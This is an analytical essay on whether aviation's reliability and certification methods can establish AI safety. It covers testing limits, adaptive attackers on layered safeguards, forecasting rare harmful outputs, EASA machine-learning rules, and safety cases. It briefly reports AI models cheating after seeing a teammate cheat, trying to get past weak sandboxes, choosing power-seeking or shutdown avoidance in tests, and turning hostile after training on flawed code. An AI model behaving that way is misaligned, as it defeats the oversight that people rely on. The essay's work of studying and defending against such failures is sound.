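
The choice of unit matters too. If a model answers two billion queries a day, one catastrophe per billion queries would mean two every day. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft, one in a billion per hour meant 0.06 expected occurrences over the whole life of the type. To match that over a single year, the model's limit would have to be about one in 12 trillion queries.

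### Why no test can confirm it

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

Confirming 10⁻⁹ this way takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The fleet in the example flies only 60 million hours in its lifetime, so engineers would need to fly 50 such fleets for their full lifetimes before they could approve the design.

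Two 1993 papers examined whether software engineers could avoid this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

A popular shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for flight control after 23 fixes. But the later bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

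Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 good hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of another million.

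Rushby's formula gives better forecasts because it starts with strong confidence that the design has no dangerous fault. Littlewood and Strigini agree that such confidence helps, but ask where it comes from. Structural engineers can get it by making a part stronger than it needs to be. Software engineers have no equivalent, because programs fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than at high levels of a measurable stress.

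A developer's track record does not give enough confidence either. If its last n products all met the standard and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that it won't.

Aviation does not apply the one-in-a-billion figure to software faults. DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, offers no guidance on predicting reliability from data about a program's development because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

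Ashmore (2014), however, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for programs that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate of the testing time falls from 114 years with 10,000 copies to 16 days with one copy.

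AI models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each short test cost a tenth of a cent, three billion tests would cost $3 million. Judging the answers would be harder. An automatic judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise 300,000 false alarms, which people would have to check.

For long tasks, cost alone rules out testing enough to show a one-in-a-billion failure rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy used about $50 of computing, so three billion such runs would cost about $150 billion.

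### Why aviation's predictions have come true anyway

Airliners have turned out about as reliable as engineers predicted, which is surprising if nobody can test for one in a billion. Downer, who studies how engineers and regulators establish facts, gives the calculations little credit for this in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). Downer argues that regulators in practice judge a new airliner by how its predecessors performed. This works because manufacturers change their designs slowly, airliners fly an enormous number of hours, and investigators go to great lengths to learn from failures.

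These habits depend on one another. Some faults appear only after very many hours of flying, and the lessons from them are often very specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets. Those lessons would be useless if the next design were completely different. Manufacturers waited for decades of military experience before they used electronic flight controls and new composite materials in airliners, even though both promised to save fuel.

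Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, the aircraft for which officials devised the one-in-a-billion figure. It had an unusual wing and new materials, and it cruised much higher than other airliners. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before the last retired in 2003. One crashed after take-off from Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators had been wrong about its safety.

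One crash gives only a rough estimate of the crash rate. With one crash in 50,000 flights, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2 million flights to 1 in 9,000, and Concorde's record was perfect until the day of the crash. Still, if the Paris crash counts as a systems failure, it is evidence against the original prediction. At four hours a flight, the fleet flew about 200,000 hours. If its systems had met the British target of one catastrophe in 10 million hours, the chance of even one in that time would have been only about 2 percent.

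The switch to composites also raises doubts about the idea that stable designs explain the safety of other airliners. Slayton and Spinardi, whom Downer cites, found that many aviation engineers see the switch as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. That reply is weak, because if every successful new design counts as stable, no evidence could refute the theory.

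The Boeing 737 MAX presents the opposite problem. It was a new version of an airliner with decades of service, yet one crashed in 2018 and another in 2019. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes these disasters to avoidable design shortcomings and suspects that Boeing's engineering culture has declined. He acknowledges that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification". An old design's long record is therefore good evidence about a new version only if the changes are harmless, which someone has to check by analysing them.

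Downer accepts that analysis is vital, but thinks it is not enough to establish failure rates anywhere near as low as one in a billion. This fits fairly well with Rushby's model, in which the initial confidence comes from analysis and the rest from experience in service.

AI models get plenty of use. At two billion queries a day, a model would pass three billion in a day and a half. But their designs are not stable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have already followed.

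One version's track record is evidence about the next only to the extent that the two behave alike, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Even consecutive versions can differ a lot. Fable 5.1 and 5.2, for example, behaved very differently when told that a task was part of a benchmark.

Lessons from failures transfer better than a safety record does, because a developer can turn each incident into a test for the next model. Aviation, however, learned many of its lessons from crashes. Learning this way suits frequent, limited harms, but not a catastrophe that society could not tolerate even once.

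Nuclear power has a similar problem, because there are only about 400 commercial reactors and their designs vary. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those reactors had little in common with others. Downer points out that if so, the years those reactors ran without an accident are also irrelevant to the others. Likewise, an AI developer that dismisses an old model's misconduct because the new model is different cannot also rely on the old model's good record.

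### What an attacker does to an average

The calculations so far assume that inputs arrive by chance. Suppose that one input in a million makes a model give dangerous help. The probability of at least one failure in n independent, random tries is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

If each try independently has a one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a million tries, and a 95 percent chance in three million. At one try a second, a million tries take about 12 days. An attacker using a thousand accounts at once could make them in about 17 minutes.

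An attacker who learns from failures needs fewer tries than one who guesses at random. Guessing a lock's six-digit code at random, with some guesses repeated, gives a 63 percent chance of opening it within a million tries. An attacker who keeps a list of failed codes is certain to open it within a million. If the lock also shows which digits are in the right place, the attacker can try 000000, then 111111 and so on, and will open it by the tenth try. A model may give similar hints, for example by answering part of a request or refusing it in a different way.

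Learning matters most when the danger is concentrated in a few inputs. Suppose every input to one model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. In another model, one input in a million always causes a failure and the rest never do. Ordinary users would see the same average:

average risk = sum over all inputs x of q(x) × r(x)

A model's average risk is the sum of q(x)r(x) over all inputs, where q(x) is the share of queries that consist of input x and r(x) is the probability that x causes a failure. Two models can have the same average of one failure per million queries even if the first has equal risk on every input and the second fails only on one rare input, where it always fails. An attacker who finds that input and sends nothing else raises the second model's failure rate to 1, while no choice of input changes the first model's rate. The average is therefore no longer useful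 when there are attackers, and a developer needs to estimate the highest r(x) among the inputs an attacker could find.

If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA also requires applicants to calculate the risk for that phase rather than average it over the whole flight. Engineers can do this because they know when an aircraft lands. AI developers usually don't know which inputs are dangerous, so they can't isolate the risk in the same way.

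Attackers also undermine the multiplication in the load-alleviation example, which requires failures to be independent. Even accidents can break this requirement. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines after it flew into volcanic ash. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts that the industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when it had to process a number too large for it. Its backup ran the same software and shut down for the same reason.

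Having separate teams write their own versions of the software does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

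Running several versions of a program makes a system much less reliable if the versions tend to fail together than if they fail independently. Suppose three versions each run once a second, fail once in a million runs, and decide by majority vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that the system's chance of failure would be about 1 in 100 million per hour if the versions were independent, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour if they were not. Testers could not rule out such dependence in a very reliable system, because versions that failed together once in 10 million hours would probably not do so in a century of testing.

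AI safeguards often come in layers. Suppose a model trained to refuse harmful requests fails to refuse 1 percent of them, and a separate filter also misses 1 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 10,000, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If both layers miss the same requests, one in 100 gets through, and an attacker who sends only those requests succeeds every time. Even if the failures are independent in ordinary use, an attacker would look for wording that defeats both layers at once. A second layer may still protect the model by making this search take longer, so the right measure of its value is the attacker's extra work rather than the product of the two error rates.

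### Measuring effort instead of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security in this way. Reliability engineers ask how long a system will run before it fails. For attacks, elapsed time can be misleading, because even a weak system will survive for years if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues replaced time with E, the effort that an attacker needs for the next breach, and defined

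R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an amount of effort e. Effort can include money, time, skill, practice on another system, or a bribe, which takes almost no time but may work better if it is larger.

They anticipated many of the difficulties AI testers now face. Attackers learn and invent new methods, so testers have no fixed mix of inputs to test against. Failed attempts also have value, because each wrong password narrows the search, and the attacker can sell that knowledge. One breach may make the next ones easy, so breaches can come in clusters. The system's owner may never notice some of them.

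AISI's figures for how long its experts need to find a jailbreak are rough measurements of E. Turning them into probabilities would take many comparable attempts. If ten equally skilled teams each attacked a safeguard for 40 hours and all failed, a developer could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 26 percent of such teams would succeed. That bound is useful, but it is far above one in a billion.

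Even a precise figure for the effort needed to break a safeguard would not give the probability of a breach in the next year, because that also depends on how many people attack and how hard they try. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left those factors out. A developer can still compare the effort with an attacker's likely reward. A safeguard that costs $1 million to break should deter a fraud worth $10,000, but not an attacker who values the result at $100 million.

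Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, followed it and reports a pilot experiment to test whether researchers could collect the necessary data. *Towards operational measures of computer security*, by Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), then described two experiments on measuring attackers' effort and reward. Testers still need a common unit of effort.

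### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

For ordinary use, testers can learn from a small test how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, as well as how many failures occurred. A model might refuse a query 9,999 times and give a harmful answer once, which suggests a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and used it to forecast failures that had not yet appeared.

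They first estimated the probability for each query in a test set. In most of their experiments they calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than asking the same question thousands of times. They then looked at how the highest probability rose as the number of queries grew.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a pattern. If the highest probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent often shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third:

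| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

A developer who saw only safe answers in the first 1,000 queries would have a warning that one of the next 100,000 could be much more dangerous. The real method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test, rather than to two points.

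Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The share rose to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

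The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off.

The method also worked fairly well in a more realistic test. The researchers sampled many full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would draw out that information more than half the time. In a separate experiment without attackers, the researchers forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points. However, the questions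 were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

Small risks can also add up. Jones and colleagues found that someone who sends many queries could be very likely to get harmful information even if each query is unlikely to work.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends this work with a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query. It also forecasts the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a given risk threshold. If F is the share of queries below the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one query in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, 100,000 new queries have a 63 percent chance of including at least one that does.

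Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to the two billion received in a single day would be a two-millionfold increase. They expect the same line to continue that far, but Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation applies. A line that fits thousands of queries may not fit billions, and nobody can check whether it does before release.

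The method also assumes that future queries resemble those in the test. In the misuse experiments, an AI model wrote the queries without seeing how the target responded, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who studies each refusal. New uses of a model could make the forecast wrong even without attackers.

Developers can reduce these problems by repeating the forecast while people use the model, as Jones and colleagues suggest. After the first million real queries, a developer could forecast the next ten million, then measure again. Rushby's account of an airliner's first months in service is similar, and it also depends on early failures not being catastrophic.

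## How do aviation regulators handle machine learning inside aircraft?

Aviation regulators are preparing to approve AI. Manufacturers want to use neural networks to find runways, detect other aircraft and warn pilots. A neural network is a program that makes many simple calculations. The settings for those calculations come from training on examples, so engineers can't trace each output to a rule somebody wrote.

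Regulators require a neural network to stop learning before approval and to work only in conditions its developers have described, and they keep it out of jobs where its mistakes would be disastrous. These restrictions restore much of the stable behaviour and known environment that the usual safety evidence depends on, but they do less to address attackers who adapt.

### A fixed model with a limited job

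EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers only models that are "frozen" when they are approved. A frozen network performs the same calculation in service as it did in the test. If it kept learning, two aircraft of the same type would soon carry different networks, and the original test results would no longer apply to either. Developers can still train a better version, but EASA expects them to keep it off the aircraft until somebody has tested and approved it.

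Britain's military air regulator, the MAA (2025), similarly recommends training models for early uses on large, high-quality datasets and then keeping them fixed.

The FAA also wants to start with low-risk uses, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), which describes a draft of the agency's roadmap for AI safety assurance. In the draft, the FAA suggested that designers plan for the AI to fail, for instance because it learned the wrong thing. The roadmap, which the FAA published later that year, distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in use.

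EASA's 2024 paper also limits how much authority a system can have. It covers Level 1, where the system helps a person who makes every decision, and Level 2, where the system may choose and carry out actions but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. It does not cover Level 3, where the system has full authority.

EASA also limits machine learning according to how much harm an error could do. Engineers give each item of aircraft software an assurance level, which determines how thoroughly they must check it. Level A applies where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, and level D where the effect would be minor. EASA will at first accept no machine learning at levels A or B. If a network learned from examples that weren't labelled with correct answers, EASA will accept it only at level D.

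This cap makes testing much more informative. Level C normally corresponds to a major failure condition, which may occur at most about once per 100,000 flight hours. Aviation doesn't apply that limit directly to software faults, but it can serve as a rough guide to scale. Testers would need about 300,000 failure-free hours to support a claim of meeting it, compared with three billion for a catastrophic condition. A thousand simulators running at normal speed could cover 300,000 hours in less than two weeks.

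### The operational design domain and its data

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a machine-learning system is approved to work, similar to the envelopes for gusts and icing. Developers list the relevant parameters, give each a range, and say which ranges depend on one another.

EASA wants the network's domain described in more detail than the operating limits for the whole system. If the network uses a camera, its domain may include image brightness and blur from vibration. The domain can also be narrower than the system's limits. For example, a landing aid might have approval for heavy rain even though its network works only in light rain and something else takes over when the rain gets worse.

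*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Pai and Escorihuela, 2023) describes an operational design domain through the data that the system will receive. Engineers can then compare the domain with the training data and look for gaps. Makers of self-driving cars usually describe a domain through scenarios instead, such as a pedestrian crossing the road at night.

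EASA calls this kind of evidence learning assurance. Developers must show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works well enough on unseen data. They must record where the data came from, how accurate it is and how people labelled it. They also need separate data sets for training, for comparing versions during development and for the final test. In safety-related uses, the final test set must not share any data points with the others, because a network could otherwise pass by memorising the answers.

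The data should also be representative and complete. Suppose 2 percent of landings at an airport take place in snow. A representative set of 10,000 images would contain about 200 with snow, but a complete set would also need enough images of snow at dusk, at night and on each runway, however rare those landings are. Developers can use standard statistical tests to check whether a set is representative in simple parameters such as altitude. Completeness is harder to check. MLEAP, a European research project, found that developers have to assess it case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgment.

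### A collision-avoidance network from start to finish

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) uses collision avoidance to show developers how to derive a domain under EASA's guidance. The following example is simpler and uses invented numbers.

Once a second, a network receives five numbers about another aircraft and recommends turning left, turning right or doing nothing. A conventional program could calculate the best advice in advance, but storing it for every situation would take too much memory. Engineers therefore train the network to approximate the program's advice.

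| Input | Range in the domain |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 0.5 to 10 nautical miles |
| Direction of the other aircraft | Any |
| Difference between the two headings | Any |
| Own speed | 100 to 250 knots |
| Other aircraft's speed | 50 to 300 knots |

The domain also requires that no third aircraft is nearby and that two independent sensors agree on the other aircraft's position.

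EASA suggests a way to check that the training data is complete. Engineers divide each of the five ranges into ten parts, which gives 100,000 boxes, and count the examples in each. A million examples spread at random would leave about five boxes empty, and the engineers could fill those by running the conventional program again. EASA normally prefers real data for the final test, but it makes an exception for networks that imitate an accurate model.

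A third aircraft would add four more inputs and raise the number of boxes to a billion, so a million examples would leave at least 99.9 percent of them empty. This check is possible because the domain is limited to one other aircraft.

**What engineers can prove.** They might want to show that the network never recommends doing nothing when another aircraft is close and approaching fast. A toy network with two inputs shows how such a proof works. Let d be the distance and c the closing speed, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let S be the network's score for turning minus its score for doing nothing:

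S = 2 × max(0, c − d) − max(0, d − 0.1)

The network recommends a turn if S is positive. Suppose "close and approaching fast" means d is at most 0.2 and c is at least 0.5. Then c − d is at least 0.3, so the first term is at least 0.6. The second term subtracts at most 0.1. S is therefore at least 0.5, so the network recommends a turn everywhere in the region, including at the infinitely many points nobody tested.

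In a real network, hundreds or thousands of such terms depend on one another. Adding up the worst case for each may give a result too pessimistic to prove anything. The proof program then has to split the region into smaller pieces, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, lists this scaling problem as a serious weakness of formal verification.

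The proof shows that the network recommends a turn, but not that the turn will prevent a collision, which also depends on the aircraft, the pilot and what the other aircraft does. Engineers can test this by simulating encounters based on real flight paths. If 300,000 of these produce no collision, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 100,000 encounters like those simulated. They also need flight tests to check that the simulated aircraft turn like real ones. EASA expects developers to test the network after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's computer, because converting it to run there may change its results slightly.

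Every second, the monitor, a conventional program, checks that all five inputs are within range, that the sensors agree and that there is only one other aircraft. If a check fails, it disconnects the network, alerts the pilot and switches to a simpler system that warns of nearby aircraft without recommending a turn. It might wait for ten seconds of valid inputs before reconnecting the network, to avoid repeatedly switching back and forth. It also records the data so engineers can see whether conditions in service are drifting from those in the training data.

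The monitor can't tell whether the network's advice is correct. EASA's cap on assurance levels would rule out a design in which a single wrong turn could cause a collision, because a collision would be catastrophic. A separate conventional system would have to block dangerous turns, or the pilot would need enough time to notice and override them. A second neural network would not get around the cap, because EASA doesn't allow lower assurance levels for items inside the machine-learning component.

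A camera that looks for runways is harder to restrict in this way. EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and no formula defines what a runway looks like. Engineers may be able to prove that small changes to a particular image won't affect the neural network's result, but not that the network will find every runway. They have to rely more on test images and on a monitor that estimates whether each new image resembles the training data. If this monitor wrongly rejected one good image in 1,000, then at ten images a second it would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Engineers could make it wait for several rejections in a row before raising an alarm, but it would then react later to a real problem.

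### Where the rules stand in late 2026

None of these documents is a binding aviation rule yet. EASA's 2024 concept paper is guidance, and it warns that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed regulations for AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They set general standards for AI systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said it was due in 2026.

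EASA is also preparing to loosen some of its restrictions. In June 2026 it released a draft of its next concept paper (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including some that operate with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August.

Engineers also need an industry standard that tells them how to produce the evidence. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on one since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but they missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and the supporting information expected in June 2027.

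Regulators can still consider individual systems in the meantime. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first AI system certified might warn pilots when they risk running off the end of a runway, and the next might detect other aircraft. Both jobs are narrow, and a pilot can check the result.

### What the documents say about attacks

In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US manufacturers, warned that the committees writing AI standards had covered unintentional errors but not deliberate attacks. Aviation's existing security standards might protect the software on the aircraft, but an attacker could also tamper with the training data or the computers used to train the network before it reached an aircraft. The association asked the SAE and EUROCAE committee to include protections in the first issue of its standard.

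This has partly changed. EASA's concept paper, published a month after the warning, asks applicants to consider three kinds of attack:

- In an evasion attack, someone makes small changes to an input that cause a large error, for example by putting marks on a runway.
- In a poisoning attack, someone alters the training data so that the network learns to misbehave.
- In an oracle attack, someone sends the network many carefully chosen inputs and studies its outputs, often to prepare for another attack.

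Applicants must document their defences and verify that they work. As a check for poisoning, EASA mentions STRIP, in which testers overlay an input with other images. If the network's output hardly ever changes, a hidden trigger in the input may be controlling it.

The industry committee is also writing a report to assess information security concerns. EUROCAE lists the report separately from the standard, and both are drafts due on 31 December 2026. The report is less than the association asked for, because it wanted the protections in the standard itself.

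EASA admits that no known protection against attacks works in all cases, and that defences for machine learning may weaken faster than those for ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely when somebody attacks them in a new way.

In the collision-avoidance example, the proof is the strongest evidence against an attacker. It covers every input in the region, so nobody can find an exception there by searching. The 300,000 simulations are weaker because an attacker could look for an encounter they missed. Neither helps if someone transmits a false position for the other aircraft. The network would give correct advice for the wrong situation, and the range checks would pass because the false numbers are plausible. Requiring two independent sensors to agree offers some protection, but only if the attacker can't deceive both.

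### How far this works for general-purpose models

A company can restrict a general-purpose model in a similar way by giving it a narrow job. Suppose an airline uses one to sort safety reports into 20 categories. A conventional program rejects any output that isn't one of the 20 labels, and staff read a report before acting on it. The reports can contain any text, including instructions meant to mislead the model, but the worst the model can do is choose the wrong label. That could still give a serious report low priority, so the airline would have to check samples from every category.

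Checking every output can replace some of the evidence about the model. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, an engineer could let a language model draft a mathematical proof if a separate program checked every step. This works only when checking is reliable and takes less effort than doing the job without AI.

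According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's new draft concept paper, the draft allows off-the-shelf language models only under strict limits on how critical their tasks can be. The draft also excludes artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could do any job, because it "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

Open conversation is much harder to restrict than a camera or a sorting task. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but testers still could not cover the meaningful ones with boxes the way they covered the collision-avoidance network's inputs.

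A camera, like a conversation, can produce more inputs than anyone could test. But engineers can describe most of what changes on an approach to a runway, such as the light, the weather and the distance, and a person can say whether a runway is in the picture. Conversations can't be described by such a short list of parameters, and people may disagree about the right answer. *Science of Safe AI* similarly says that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for systems that control machines.

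Freezing the model also helps less with a language model. The collision-avoidance network receives five numbers, but a language model's input includes the conversation so far and any web pages or files it has read. A frozen language model can therefore still change its behaviour a lot, as Vaid's agents did after seeing a teammate cheat.

A company can restrict an agent's tools instead of its conversations. A programming agent that can reach only a copy of one project can't send emails or delete customers' records, whatever someone asks it to do. Something outside the model has to enforce the restriction, as the monitor does in the aircraft. In AISI's July 2026 exercise, for example, cutting off Mythos 5's internet connection would probably have kept its actions inside the simulated network, even if the model had still misunderstood the exercise. But a block must also withstand the model's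 attempts to get past it, and weak sandboxes did not always do so in AISI's tests of Mythos 5.2.

Every tool a company takes away makes the agent less useful. People buy general-purpose agents partly because these agents can browse the web, write programs and use other companies' services, often in combinations the developer never planned. A monitor that stopped the agent whenever it met something unfamiliar would interrupt much of that work.

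A backup is also harder to provide for an AI agent. When the collision-avoidance network disconnects, the pilot is still flying the aircraft. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system, the records may be in two places and nobody may know which are correct. The company would have to plan for that, for example by keeping the old system running until someone has checked the new one.

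## Which aviation rules of evidence still work for AI?

Aviation regulators make neural networks fit their rules by limiting the networks to narrow tasks. Developers of general-purpose models usually can't do this, so they need to know which of aviation's rules of evidence still work without its assumptions about physics, weather and attackers. Researchers disagree about whether to apply aviation's approach to AI at all.

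### The dispute over aviation as a model

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for regulating AI in the United States, closely follows the FAA's approval process. A developer planning to use more than a certain amount of computing would need permission before training. During training, the developer and a new federal agency would agree on a list of requirements and on experiments to show that the model met them. The developer would then run the experiments, and the agency would check the results and repeat some of the work. An approval would say where and how the developer could use the model, and the agency could later suspend or revoke it.

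The proposal argues that AI companies develop products in much the same stages as aircraft makers. Both design a product, spend heavily on a prototype, test it, release it and keep watching it. But it also names five obstacles that it calls "deep":

- A company might use a model that the agency has not approved, perhaps secretly among its own staff.
- The list of requirements might miss a serious danger.
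- The experiments might not reliably show that a model meets the requirements.
- A threshold based on computing might let dangerous models through as training becomes more efficient.
- The process might slow American companies too much.

An incomplete list of hazards may be the worst of these problems. Aviation regulators have had decades to learn what goes wrong on aircraft, yet they foresaw that a pilot might collapse and overlooked that one might crash the plane deliberately, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. AI regulators would have only a few years of experience to work from.

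Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers have borrowed too little from established practice. Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. In industries that use them, engineers start the safety case alongside the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They record each hazard, how they tried to remove or reduce it, and who accepted the remaining risk.

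AI researchers usually write a safety case after training, to argue that a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft engines are safe because of careful decisions throughout their development, not because nothing crashed during testing. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries, a justification that fails if AI researchers leave out the methods that produced that success.

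The FAA's practice supports this criticism. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and looks for evidence that engineers checked the requirements and the design at each stage. But a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence when nobody can predict their effects. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of flawed code made it hostile in unrelated conversations. A complete training record would have helped to explain this afterwards, but probably not to predict it.

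The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks safety engineering is the wrong field to copy. An aircraft has a huge number of parts that engineers understand, and the hard part is managing how they work together. An AI agent may consist of one model and a few tools, but nobody understands the model as well as engineers understand aircraft parts. The danger also comes from an adversary, who may be a human user or the AI itself. A defender of this view compared the problem to protecting a company from its own employees.

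One reply to Shlegeris was that this gap reflects a lack of skill, and that alignment research should close it. If researchers learned to build models that reliably shared their developers' aims, a safety case would not have to treat the AI as an enemy. Shlegeris accepted that this was possible in theory. But human attackers would remain, and the possibility doesn't help a developer who has to decide about a model this month.

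Some of aviation's rules of evidence depend on how an aircraft and its surroundings behave, while others only govern how people collect and judge evidence. In much of this dispute, people judge aviation's methods as a whole, without separating the two kinds of rules.

| Aviation's rule | What it needs | Verdict for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the claim and the method before the test | None of the three preconditions | Works |
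| Test the same thing that people will use | Stable behaviour | Works if the test covers tools, instructions and safeguards as well as weights |
| Let someone other than the maker judge the evidence | None of the three preconditions | Works |
| Justify assumptions, and be more cautious where nobody can validate them | None of the three preconditions | Works, but the right amount of caution is uncertain |
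| Assume that any single part will fail | Independent backups | Works |
| Set an envelope and a margin | A known environment and no adaptive attacker | Works only where something outside the model enforces the limits |
| Set a target probability | All three preconditions | Fails for catastrophes |
| Report failures and withdraw unsafe designs | Someone who notices failures and controls the copies | Works for models that the company runs itself |

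### Agreeing on the claim before the test

The FAA advises applicants to reach an early agreement with the agency on how they will show compliance. This works for any product because the agreement limits the tester's freedom.

Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing any one version of a test by luck. If the developer runs five versions and reports the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 41 percent, provided the results are independent. AI developers have a lot of this freedom because they can vary the prompts, tools, token budget and number of attempts.

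The closest AI practice is the safety framework, in which a company states in advance which abilities will trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its thresholds AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind calls them Critical Capability Levels. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. But publishing a framework is weaker than agreeing on one, because the company still chooses the thresholds and the tests.

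In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger that AI might automate AI research, relying partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems with its sample size and with the detail and framing of its questions. The two organisations could have settled these points before anyone answered the survey, but afterwards METR could only discount the results.

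METR also found a problem with the claim itself, because Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. A better survey would not have fixed this, so the parties need to agree on what they are trying to rule out before they discuss how to test for it.

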